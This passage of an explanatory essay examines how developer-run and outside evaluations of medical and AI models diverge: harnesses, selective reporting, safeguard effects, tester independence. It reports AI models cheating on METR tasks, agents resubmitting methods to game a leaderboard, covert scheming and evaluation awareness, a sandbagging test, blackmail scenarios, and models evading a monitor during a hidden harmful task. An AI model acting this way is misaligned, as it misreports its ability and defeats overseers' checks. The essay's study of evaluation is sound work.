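The bottom row is the fair test because the researcher picks the variant and the setting on other patients' data. In that test, the error rate returns to its original level. With 22 patients, the difference between 12.9% and 22.5% is about two people.

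Jelizarow and colleagues think most researchers who report only the best variant of their method don't mean to mislead. Developing a method involves trying variants, perhaps for months, and by the end nobody remembers how many failed. Testing the final version on fresh data removes this bias, but not another one they mention. A researcher looks for a bug when her own method gives a terrible result, but tends to believe a terrible result from a rival's method. Any bug in the rival's method will still be there when she runs it on the fresh data.

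### A sepsis warning that came late

In the best-known medical case, Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, supplied a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 for the model. The AUC, the usual measure for such models, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher risk score than one who doesn't. A coin flip has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has 1.

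In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 stays in their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. Since an AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, the model had lost between half and three fifths of its advantage. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

Much of the gap seems to come from timing. The Michigan team counted only the scores from before sepsis began. When they also counted scores from the next three hours, the AUC rose to 0.80, well inside Epic's range. By then doctors may already have ordered tests and antibiotics, which the model could use as clues. A warning based on those orders can be very accurate without helping the doctor, who already suspects sepsis.

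Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital. In 2022 it changed the model's definition of sepsis, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. In 2024 another Michigan team reported that the sepsis model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from any point in the stay, 0.62 when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 when they counted only those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. A hospital needs the figure for predictions made early enough to tell clinicians something they don't already know.

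### Few AI scores have a second source

Developers of language models publish their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a marking rule. Outside groups publish scores too, but rarely for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered 101,955 results from the public record up to June 2026, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of a model and a benchmark.

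That party is often an outsider. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, only third parties had reported results for 383 of 401 models, only the developer for six, and both for 12. So outsiders do test developers' models, but the 98.2% means that hardly any score, from anyone, has a second one to compare it with.

Reuel and colleagues compared groups of scores that several organisations had reported for the same metric. In 94 of 181 groups (52%), the highest and lowest scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated this gap regardless of who reported the higher score, so it is not evidence that developers inflate their scores.

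The cited examples are disagreements between outsiders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Meta, which made the model, reported neither figure. Llama 3.2 came in several sizes, so the two may have tested different ones. For OpenAI's GPT-5 on a maths benchmark, scores from three organisations ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%, and both extremes came from outside OpenAI.

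Some of the 94 gaps may not be real disagreements. The software that matched benchmark names was right only 77.4% of the time in a check, so some groups may mix different tests. The 5% limit also doesn't account for chance. On a benchmark with 30 questions, a difference of two answers exceeds it.

Readers usually can't find out why two scores differ. For 96.5% of results, the report left out the limit on the length of the model's answers or its "temperature", which controls how random its choice of words is. Reuel and colleagues found 180 combinations that both a developer and a third party had reported. The developers gave none of these settings, and the third parties gave about a sixth of them. Comparing the scores for those 180 combinations could show whether developers' scores are higher on average, which would be more useful than another count of disagreements.

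### Three disputed scores

In each of the three cases below, the details are known and very different scores appear under the same model name.

| | o3 on FrontierMath | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | over 25%, about 10% | 62.7%, 99.9% | 11.3, 71 and over 270 hours |
| Evaluator | different | same | same |
| Model version | different | same | same |
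| Problems | different | same | same |
| Harness or computing | different | different | same |
| Treatment of cheating | not at issue | not at issue | different |

The harness is the software around the model during a test, which supplies its prompts, tools and memory and limits its attempts.

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems on which no earlier model had passed 2%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, ran the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got about 10%. Many people concluded that OpenAI had exaggerated.

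Epoch itself was more careful, noting that it had used a newer set of 290 problems, while OpenAI's result came from an older set of 180. OpenAI might also have used a better harness and given the model more computing time. The released o3, tuned for everyday use, was a different version from the one OpenAI had tested.

The problem set alone probably can't explain the drop. A model that solves a quarter of 180 problems has solved 45. If the newer set kept all of those and the model failed all 110 added problems, it would still score 45 out of 290, or nearly 16%. With 290 problems, chance moves a score of 10% by only about 3.5 points either way. So the model version, the computing power or the harness must have mattered as well, unless Epoch dropped many of the problems that o3 could solve.

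ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs a series of reasoning tests, evaluated both versions, which provides some evidence about the effect of the version. On its first test, ARC-AGI-1, the December model scored 75.7% with the smaller of two computing budgets, and the released model scored 53% at medium effort. The score fell by about 23 points even though the evaluator was the same.

Epoch was also not a complete outsider, since OpenAI had paid for the problems and had access to most of them. That would normally help the developer, yet Epoch's figure was the low one. What OpenAI can fairly be blamed for is announcing a score for a model that its customers never got. (FrontierMath has since become much easier for AI. OpenAI reports 98% for GPT-6 Astra on its hardest tier.)

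ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in simple games without telling it the rules and scores it on how few actions it needs compared with people. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses and published both sets of results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. Between actions, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the record when it gets too long.

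| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The two famous scores, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, are the best for each setup and come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, the model scores between 36 and 81 points higher with the Provider Adapter. It does better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The maximum-effort run cost about $17,000 with the Provider Adapter, compared with $26,000 with the Standard harness.

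One outside body ran every evaluation, so the gap between the scores doesn't call anyone's honesty into question. But if OpenAI had published only the 99.9% and ARC Prize only the 62.7%, it would have looked as if OpenAI had badly inflated its results.

OpenAI had already raised the issue in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), where it complained that the official harness understated the ability of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and, in long games, its oldest moves too. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the record. Some suspicion was reasonable, since OpenAI was arguing that its own product deserved a better score. ARC Prize's later runs support the explanation, though they used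 a newer model and a different set of games.

This is the "high fidelity" argument from crime prevention again, that the developer gets more out of the product because it knows how to use it. The argument is stronger here than it was for Multisystemic Therapy because a programmer can switch on the same two settings, while a county can't easily copy the inventor's supervision of therapists.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter is closer to what a customer would use. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra's lead is 55 points instead of 92. That is still an enormous improvement, but the other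 37 points came from changing the harness.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon". This is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. While measuring GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). Under that rule, Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours. Counting those attempts as successes raised it to over 270 hours.

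METR also calculated an estimate without the cheating attempts, which was 71 hours. But this removed the results for several of the longest tasks, and The Decoder reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. According to R&D World, the confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of its three estimates as robust.

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest, although the evaluator, the model and the attempts were the same. No developer's figure is involved, so the case isn't evidence of whether developers score their models generously. But it shows how far apart two honest teams' results could be if they chose different sensible-sounding rules and each reported only one number. Their results could differ even under the same rule. OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, which presumably made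 cheating easier to spot. A team without that access might miss some of it and count those attempts as successes.

OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication because METR had seen confidential information. This makes METR less independent than a reader might assume, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI changed the post.

### Choosing what to publish

None of these three cases shows a developer picking its best result from many. There is better evidence of that elsewhere.

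*One prompt is not enough* (2026) studies embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare meanings. The researchers ran each model with many wordings of the instructions and compared the results with the developer's published score. For most models, the published score was above the median across wordings. The innocent explanation is that developers report the score from the wording that worked best during development. Customers may well get the published score if they use the same wording, but should expect a lower one if they write their own.

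Developers also choose how to report their rivals' scores. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on models that anyone can download. In 22 of them, the developers copied at least some rivals' scores from other reports. They reran the models they compared against under one setup in only eight reports, and only eight reports included any third-party test. A developer that tunes the harness for its own model but copies an old score for a rival's is doing roughly what drug companies did when they tested a rival drug at the wrong dose. But the developer may have to copy the score if it can't run the rival's model.

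The clearest evidence on private testing concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that rates models by visitors' votes. Visitors type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the Arena had let a few companies test several versions privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4.

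Suppose the 27 versions are equally good and chance gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. A 20-point lead on the Arena's scale means winning only about 53% of votes, but Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, point to public boasting about leads of 5 to 20 points.

In practice the versions differ in quality, so part of the gain is real. If their true ratings also have a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking version will appear about 28 points better than the average version but will really be about 14 points better. Testing many versions is then a good way to find a better model, but publishing the winner's rating from the same votes used to pick it overstates its quality by about 14 points. A fresh round of voting would remove that excess.

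The version on the leaderboard may also differ from the one released to the public. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked second in April 2025, was a version tuned for conversation. The ordinary release ranked 32nd when the Arena tested it. As with o3, the outsiders used the same procedure on a different version of the model.

Companies that appear on the Arena more often also collect more of its questions, which are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. This resembles the vocabulary test of the 20 taught words, except that here an outsider wrote the test and the developer saw what was on it.

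Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and had complained that the Arena showed them too rarely. They disclose this. The Arena's operators replied that any company was free to submit more versions. That answers the charge of favouritism, but publishing only the best rating from several versions still tends to inflate the result. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every rating permanently, including those of private versions, much as the nudge units kept a record of every trial.

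An outside evaluator can have a stake in the results. Bansal and Maini note that Scale AI ranks language models and also sells training data to some of the companies that make them. A milder danger is that the people who write the training data share the judges' tastes. To simulate this, Bansal and Maini trained one copy of a model on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then used GPT-4o and Claude as judges. GPT-4o preferred the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers 51% of the time, while Claude preferred it 39% of the time.

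The judge matters far less when answers are either right or wrong. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, GPT-5.4 marked every model's answers, including its own. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-marked the same answers, the two models agreed 99.6% of the time. GPT-5.4's score was 0.22 percentage points higher under its own marking, and no other model's score changed by more than that.

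## AI safeguards and alignment training: developers' results and outside tests

A benchmark score describes one model in one condition, so to show that a safeguard works, a developer needs to measure how often the same model fails with and without it. The difference is the safeguard's effect. Some safeguards are separate from the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. Alignment training changes the model itself so that it behaves more as its developer intends, and its effect is the drop in the failure rate after training.

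Suppose a model complies with 40% of a set of harmful requests with its filter off and 4% with it on. The filter's effect is 36 percentage points. If the developer publishes only the 4%, readers can't tell whether the filter had any effect, because the model might have refused nearly all the requests without it.

The developer may compare the new model with its previous one, which complied with 20% of the requests. The older model is a non-equivalent comparison group, because the two models probably differ in size and training data as well as in their filters. If the new model would have complied with only 6% of the requests without its filter, the filter accounts for two of the 16 points of improvement. If it would have complied with 40%, perhaps because it can answer questions that defeated the older model, the 16-point improvement is less than half of the filter's effect.

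### Failure rates with and without a safeguard

An outside tester may find a way around the filter, or may write more persuasive requests. The table continues the invented example.

| | Filter off | Filter on | Effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's test | 40% | 4% | 36 |
| Outsider finds a way around the filter | 40% | 12% | 28 |
| Outsider also writes more persuasive requests | 60% | 12% | 48 |

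In the second row, the effect shrank by 22%, less than the 41% in school programmes, but three times as many harmful requests get through. In the last row, just as many get through, but the effect is a third larger than the developer's. A shrinkage figure for a safeguard therefore means little without the two rates it is calculated from.

AI developers have a reason to hide the failure rate without a safeguard, because a high rate reflects badly on their own model. The maker of a reading programme doesn't have this problem, since low scores in the comparison classrooms don't embarrass it. A developer that wants to look good may leave the rate out, even though that also hides how much the safeguard reduces failures.

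Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation FAR.AI, argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should test their models both before and after adding safety measures, and report both results. They found that most companies reported only one or the other. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic reported tests of "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 but none with the safety measures in place, while Google did the reverse for Gemini 1.5. DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1.

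Bowen and colleagues then tried to apply the idea themselves. They couldn't get models without safeguards, so they used chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both got 70% to 75% right. The team then rewrote the questions as requests someone building a chemical weapon might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Since the two models scored about the same on the harmless questions, o1 probably had better safeguards. But the results don't measure the effect of either model's safeguards, because a compliance rate can't be meaningfully subtracted from a rate of correct answers.

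Those models date from 2024 and early 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reviewed the main models of nine developers, using evidence up to June 2026. It credits four of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI) with testing for dangerous abilities on versions that refuse less or not at all. Such tests show what a model could do if every safeguard failed, but not how often the safeguards fail, so a developer can publish the results and still leave out the two rates needed to calculate the safeguards' effect.

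A model is scheming when it secretly works against its developer's intentions. In July 2025 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) complained that many tests for scheming lacked hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* A control condition might be the same scenario without the reason to misbehave. If a model breaks the rules equally often in both versions, it may only be confused.

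### Who pays the testers and who approves their reports

Wolf counted a school study as a developer study if the developer paid for it, even when a university team did all the work. By that rule, a safety test counts as the AI developer's own if the developer hired the testers, although the industry usually calls such tests "third-party".

According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and no payment depends on the results. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish, to protect confidential information and check facts.

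The table shows the arrangements the Future of Life Institute recorded for four recent models. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour, and CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A "helpful-only" version is a model its developer has trained to answer any request.

| Model and testers | Money | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5: AISI and CAISI | No financial ties | Early versions and the final candidate | OpenAI must approve results from before release |
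| GPT-5.5: Apollo, SecureBio and Irregular | Pay on offer; not listed as free of financial ties | Early versions and the final candidate | OpenAI must approve results from before release |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7: AISI | Not specified | Unreleased versions, some with full reasoning | After Anthropic's review and possible redaction |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro: Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Google DeepMind pays | Versions without the relevant filters | Google DeepMind writes a summary and has the final say |
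| Meta's Muse Spark: Apollo, Irregular, Scale AI and others | Not specified | Up to helpful-only versions | Not specified |

Only the tests in the first row clearly count as independent under Wolf's rule. Even for those tests, OpenAI gives testers free access to its models when they need it, much as drug companies supplied drugs for some of the government's heart trials.

Things other than payment can also compromise a tester. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an independent evaluation as one in which evaluators can use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue testing over time. An unpaid tester doesn't meet this definition if they need the developer's permission to publish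 and its goodwill to get access to the next model.

Measuring a safeguard's effect means comparing the model's rates with and without it, and few outside testers can do that and publish freely. Once GPT-5.5 is on sale, anyone can test it and publish without asking OpenAI, but the public version comes with its safeguards on, so these testers can usually measure only the rate with safeguards. Testers who get a version without them work under an agreement, and OpenAI must approve what they publish from the period before release. If developers approved favourable comparisons more readily than unfavourable ones, the published effects would be too large even if every test was sound, just as drugs look more effective when unfavourable trials go unpublished.

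Developers may also grade the results of outside tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside organisations chose their own methods for testing an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google's experts then rated how severe the harms were.

An outsider can also check a developer's evidence without rerunning the tests. The non-profit METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developer. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted version, and METR agreed with the report's risk assessment. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of an independent review of the developer's own dangerous-capability tests for any of the nine models in its 2026 index.

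### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. People quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

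Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff now have office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

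Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work directly and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Under the rule from education research, Faculty's evaluations would count as developer studies, however honestly Faculty worked.

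OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo and two other organisations in November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that their access was nothing like an employee's. METR's first assessment will cover a single training run, and none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The terms for Apollo address selective reporting. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any cuts affect its conclusions.

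From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer can still pay the auditor, so Wolf's rule would again count the audit as one of the developer's studies. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under its safety framework, which needn't involve remeasuring any failure rate.

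Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) explain in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that under a law California passed in September 2026, the state will certify independent evaluators, but developers don't have to use them. They think developers still largely control what evaluators examine, who does the work, who pays and what the public learns. The EU's code of practice for AI developers comes closest to supplying the missing failure rate, because its signatories agree to give outside evaluators adequate access, which can include model versions with the fewest safety measures. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity, goes further than any of these arrangements by both choosing and paying the evaluator.

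### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their own alignment tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could complete the tests. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

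Anthropic compared four OpenAI models with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Much of the testing used an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user in thousands of long conversations to provoke bad behaviour. Another Claude model scored the results, usually with the tested model's identity hidden. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated more readily with harmful requests than the Claude models did. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed the Claude models on most tests, but it refused more harmless requests.

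Bowman and colleagues chose not to make precise comparisons between the two companies' models. They had more access to their own models and more experience with them. They had also built the harness for Claude, and it described tools in plain text instead of using OpenAI's built-in tool system. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often by saying they would use a tool and then stopping. The harness also discarded the models' reasoning between turns, the same problem OpenAI later complained about on ARC-AGI-3.

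In a safety test, a developer's tool set-up can make a rival's model look safer by making it perform worse. One of Anthropic's tests asked each model to complete an ordinary task while also carrying out a harmful one without a monitoring model noticing. The Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's, so they appeared riskier. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own tool set-up, which had also hindered OpenAI's models on the ordinary task.

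The scenarios may also have been harder on Claude. Anthropic had designed some of them around Claude's known faults, including one that tempts a model to commit blackmail. It then had to modify them for o3 and o4-mini, so it couldn't directly compare their blackmail rates (9% and 1%) with those of other models. The automated auditor's scores also depended on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts. Bowman and colleagues consider the absolute scores meaningless but think clear differences between models usually reflect real differences in behaviour.

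### What an exchange could measure

If two developers did produce comparable figures, an exchange could show whether each one's tests favour its own model. These failure rates are invented:

| | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's tests | 4% | 8% |
| Lab B's tests | 7% | 5% |

On lab A's tests, A's model fails 4 points less often than B's. On lab B's tests, it fails 2 points more often. If neither lab's tests favoured its own model, the two differences would be the same. The home advantage is half the gap between them:

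((4 − 8) − (7 − 5)) / 2 = −3

Each lab's model therefore looks 3 points safer on that lab's tests. Averaging the two differences cancels this advantage and gives (−4 + 2) / 2 = −1, so A's model is about 1 point safer than B's.

The calculation works even if one lab's tests are much harsher, provided the harshness adds the same number of points to both models' failure rates. If harsher tests multiply the rates instead, the labs should compare ratios. A's model fails half as often as B's model on A's tests and 1.4 times as often on B's tests. The square root of 0.5/1.4 is about 0.6, so each model seems to fail about 40% less often on its own developer's tests.

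The method also assumes that both labs test the same versions of the models, with the same safeguards on or off. The labs' home advantages can differ, but the method recovers only their average. If A's tests favoured A's model by 5 points and B's tests favoured B's model by 1, the result would be 3.

The uncertainty in the 3-point estimate also depends on sample size. With 1,000 conversations for each of the four rates, the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 points. With 100, it would run from about −1.6 to 7.6, so the labs couldn't rule out that there was no home advantage.

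Even if models really do score better on their own developers' tests, that wouldn't prove that anyone had cheated. Each lab has probably used similar tests to find and fix faults during training, so its model has in effect been prepared for them, as happened with the vocabulary test of the 20 taught words. An unsuitable harness could also produce this advantage, or hide it by impairing the other lab's model so much that it can't do harm.

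These are also failure rates for finished models, so they can't show whether labs exaggerate the effect of a safeguard. To test that, each lab would have to evaluate both models with and without the safeguard, which would give eight figures instead of four.

### Training models not to scheme

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported an experiment in which they trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read a short set of rules against covert behaviour and reason about them before acting. They measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information, before and after the training. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, a reduction of about 97% in each.

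The researchers measured this on 26 sets of tests that differed from the training material, so the models hadn't simply memorised the right answers. But OpenAI trained the models and helped write the report, so it is a developer study even though Apollo is a separate organisation. Outsiders also can't repeat the training on o3 without OpenAI's help.

A more serious difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The models' written reasoning often referred to a possible test, and the researchers found that this awareness made covert actions less frequent. Some of the good behaviour might therefore disappear in ordinary use. A similar problem arose when farmers changed what they planted after researchers drew their attention to an evaluation.

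Evaluation awareness could even make training that does nothing useful appear to work. In a hypothetical case, a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the model recognises | 20% | 60% |
| Failure rate in the tests it doesn't recognise | 10% | 10% |
| Failure rate across all tests | 8% | 4% |

The measured failure rate falls from 8% to 4%, but the model is as likely as before to misbehave when it thinks a situation is real. An independent team that repeated the tests would get the same results, which would show only that both teams had run the same flawed test correctly.

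Apollo later tested whether GPT-5.5 would underperform when a high score might lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), the model still answered practically everything correctly. But in 52% of these samples, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the versions without those consequences. This suspicion makes its correct answers weaker evidence of how it would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

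Apollo needed OpenAI's permission to read that reasoning. An outsider with only the public version would have seen the nearly perfect scores and had much less reason to doubt them.

### AI agents that look for better training methods

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used AI agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to comply with harmful requests) and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Two of the three authors are affiliated with Anthropic. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and worked on small models that anyone can download, such as Llama-3.2-3B.

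Five agents worked on each kind of failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a method, train the model for about half an hour and get back a score. A shared leaderboard ranked all the methods. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance that the training had closed:

share closed = (trained score − untrained score) / (perfect score − untrained score)

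If a model behaves well in 40% of cases before training and 70% after, the training has eliminated half the failures. In the sycophancy experiments, the complete system eliminated 23% of the failures in one comparison and 29% in another.

Each kind of failure had three to five benchmarks, and the agents had to do well on all of them. Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. Shares of 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.43 but a geometric mean of 0.32, and a method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero overall. To prevent agents from making a model safe by making it useless, they also rejected methods that significantly damaged its performance in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

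Each failure had one further benchmark that the agents never saw. On these held-out benchmarks, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model for all ten failures. But when agents had only one benchmark to improve, their methods didn't carry over to other tests.

Chen and colleagues then used the held-out scores to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. Picking the methods with the highest scores made those scores less trustworthy, so the researchers ran a test that had played no part in the choice. They used Petri, a tool that tests a model through conversations meant to provoke misbehaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every type of failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

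This is much better protection against overfitting than the school developers' vocabulary tests had. Still, researchers who have worked at Anthropic helped to write Petri, so it isn't strictly independent. All the results also come from the team that built the system. Others could check them fairly easily, because the code, the benchmarks and the small models are public.

Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' methods with 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. On each of the seven kinds of failure that the humans worked on, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea. But the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing the scores, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. As with the 27 versions that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the best of so many scores is probably too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias and don't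 treat the result as a direct comparison.

Some agents tried to exploit chance in this way. A monitoring system found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, and ten involved training data that copied the format of a benchmark. Chen and colleagues excluded all 39, but a human developer who reruns a test until the result looks good leaves less of a record.

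In a smaller experiment, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, it had raised the model's score on Petri to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This time the agent was trying to improve the Petri score itself, so the 65% probably overstates the model's alignment somewhat. The researchers did reject any method that made the model more likely to recognise a test, which guards against the false improvement in the invented example above.

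### Developers that publish bad news

Developers do not always tilt their safety results in their own favour. Anthropic reported that o3, a competitor's model, had done as well as its own models or better. Its blackmail study also made its own model look very bad. According to Transformer, the researchers wanted a shocking demonstration and kept closing off the model's harmless options until it misbehaved. The resulting blackmail rate was almost certainly higher than in ordinary use, whereas a simple commercial bias would have lowered it.

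A developer also has commercial reasons to want accurate results. It would rather find a dangerous fault in its model before its customers do, while it can still delay the release. Drug companies may have had a similar motive in the animal studies of statins.

Anthropic's two reports suggest that developers don't suppress every unfavourable result, but they don't show how many remain private. Publishing bad news can help a company that wants a reputation for caution, and an alarming test may attract more attention to its research than a reassuring one. Most of the bad news concerns how a model behaves rather than how well its safeguards work, so a company could be frank about its model's faults and still overestimate how well it had fixed them.

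In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Outside testers have also found ways past developers' safeguards against misuse. Such findings help developers repair their defences, but a list of vulnerabilities doesn't provide a failure rate to compare with the developer's own.

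None of the studies described here estimates a developer effect for AI safety results. The 2025 exchange came closest, and Bowman and colleagues had good reasons not to turn it into a number. OpenAI already gives some outside cybersecurity and biology testers access to its models both with and without safeguards. To estimate the effect, OpenAI and a tester with no financial ties to it would need to agree on the model version, the requests and how much effort an attacker may use, and then each publish both failure rates. They would have to repeat this for many safeguards, since a single pair of results could differ by chance.

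## Tests for dangerous AI capabilities

The makers of a reading programme want their trial to find a large effect. An AI developer that tests whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon usually wants to find a small one, because a large effect can delay the release or oblige the developer to add costly protections. If developers lean towards the answer they want, outside tests should find models more capable of harm than the developers' own tests did, so the measured effect would grow instead of shrinking.

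In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) note that developers arguably have an incentive to test too little or underreport what they find, and that readers might therefore put more trust in outside bodies such as the UK government's AISI.

Developers also have reasons to report a high score. Drug companies will pay for the same knowledge of biology that could help an attacker. A developer may also get better results from its own model than outsiders do, as OpenAI did on ARC-AGI-3.

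| Cause | Outside result, compared with the developer's |
|---|---|
| Developer wants to release the model quickly and cheaply | Larger |
| Outside group gains attention from an alarming result | Larger |
| Outside testers know the danger better or spend more on the test | Larger |
| Developer wants to advertise a powerful model | Smaller |
| Developer has better access and gets more out of the model | Smaller |
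| Developer reports its best score from several attempts | Smaller |

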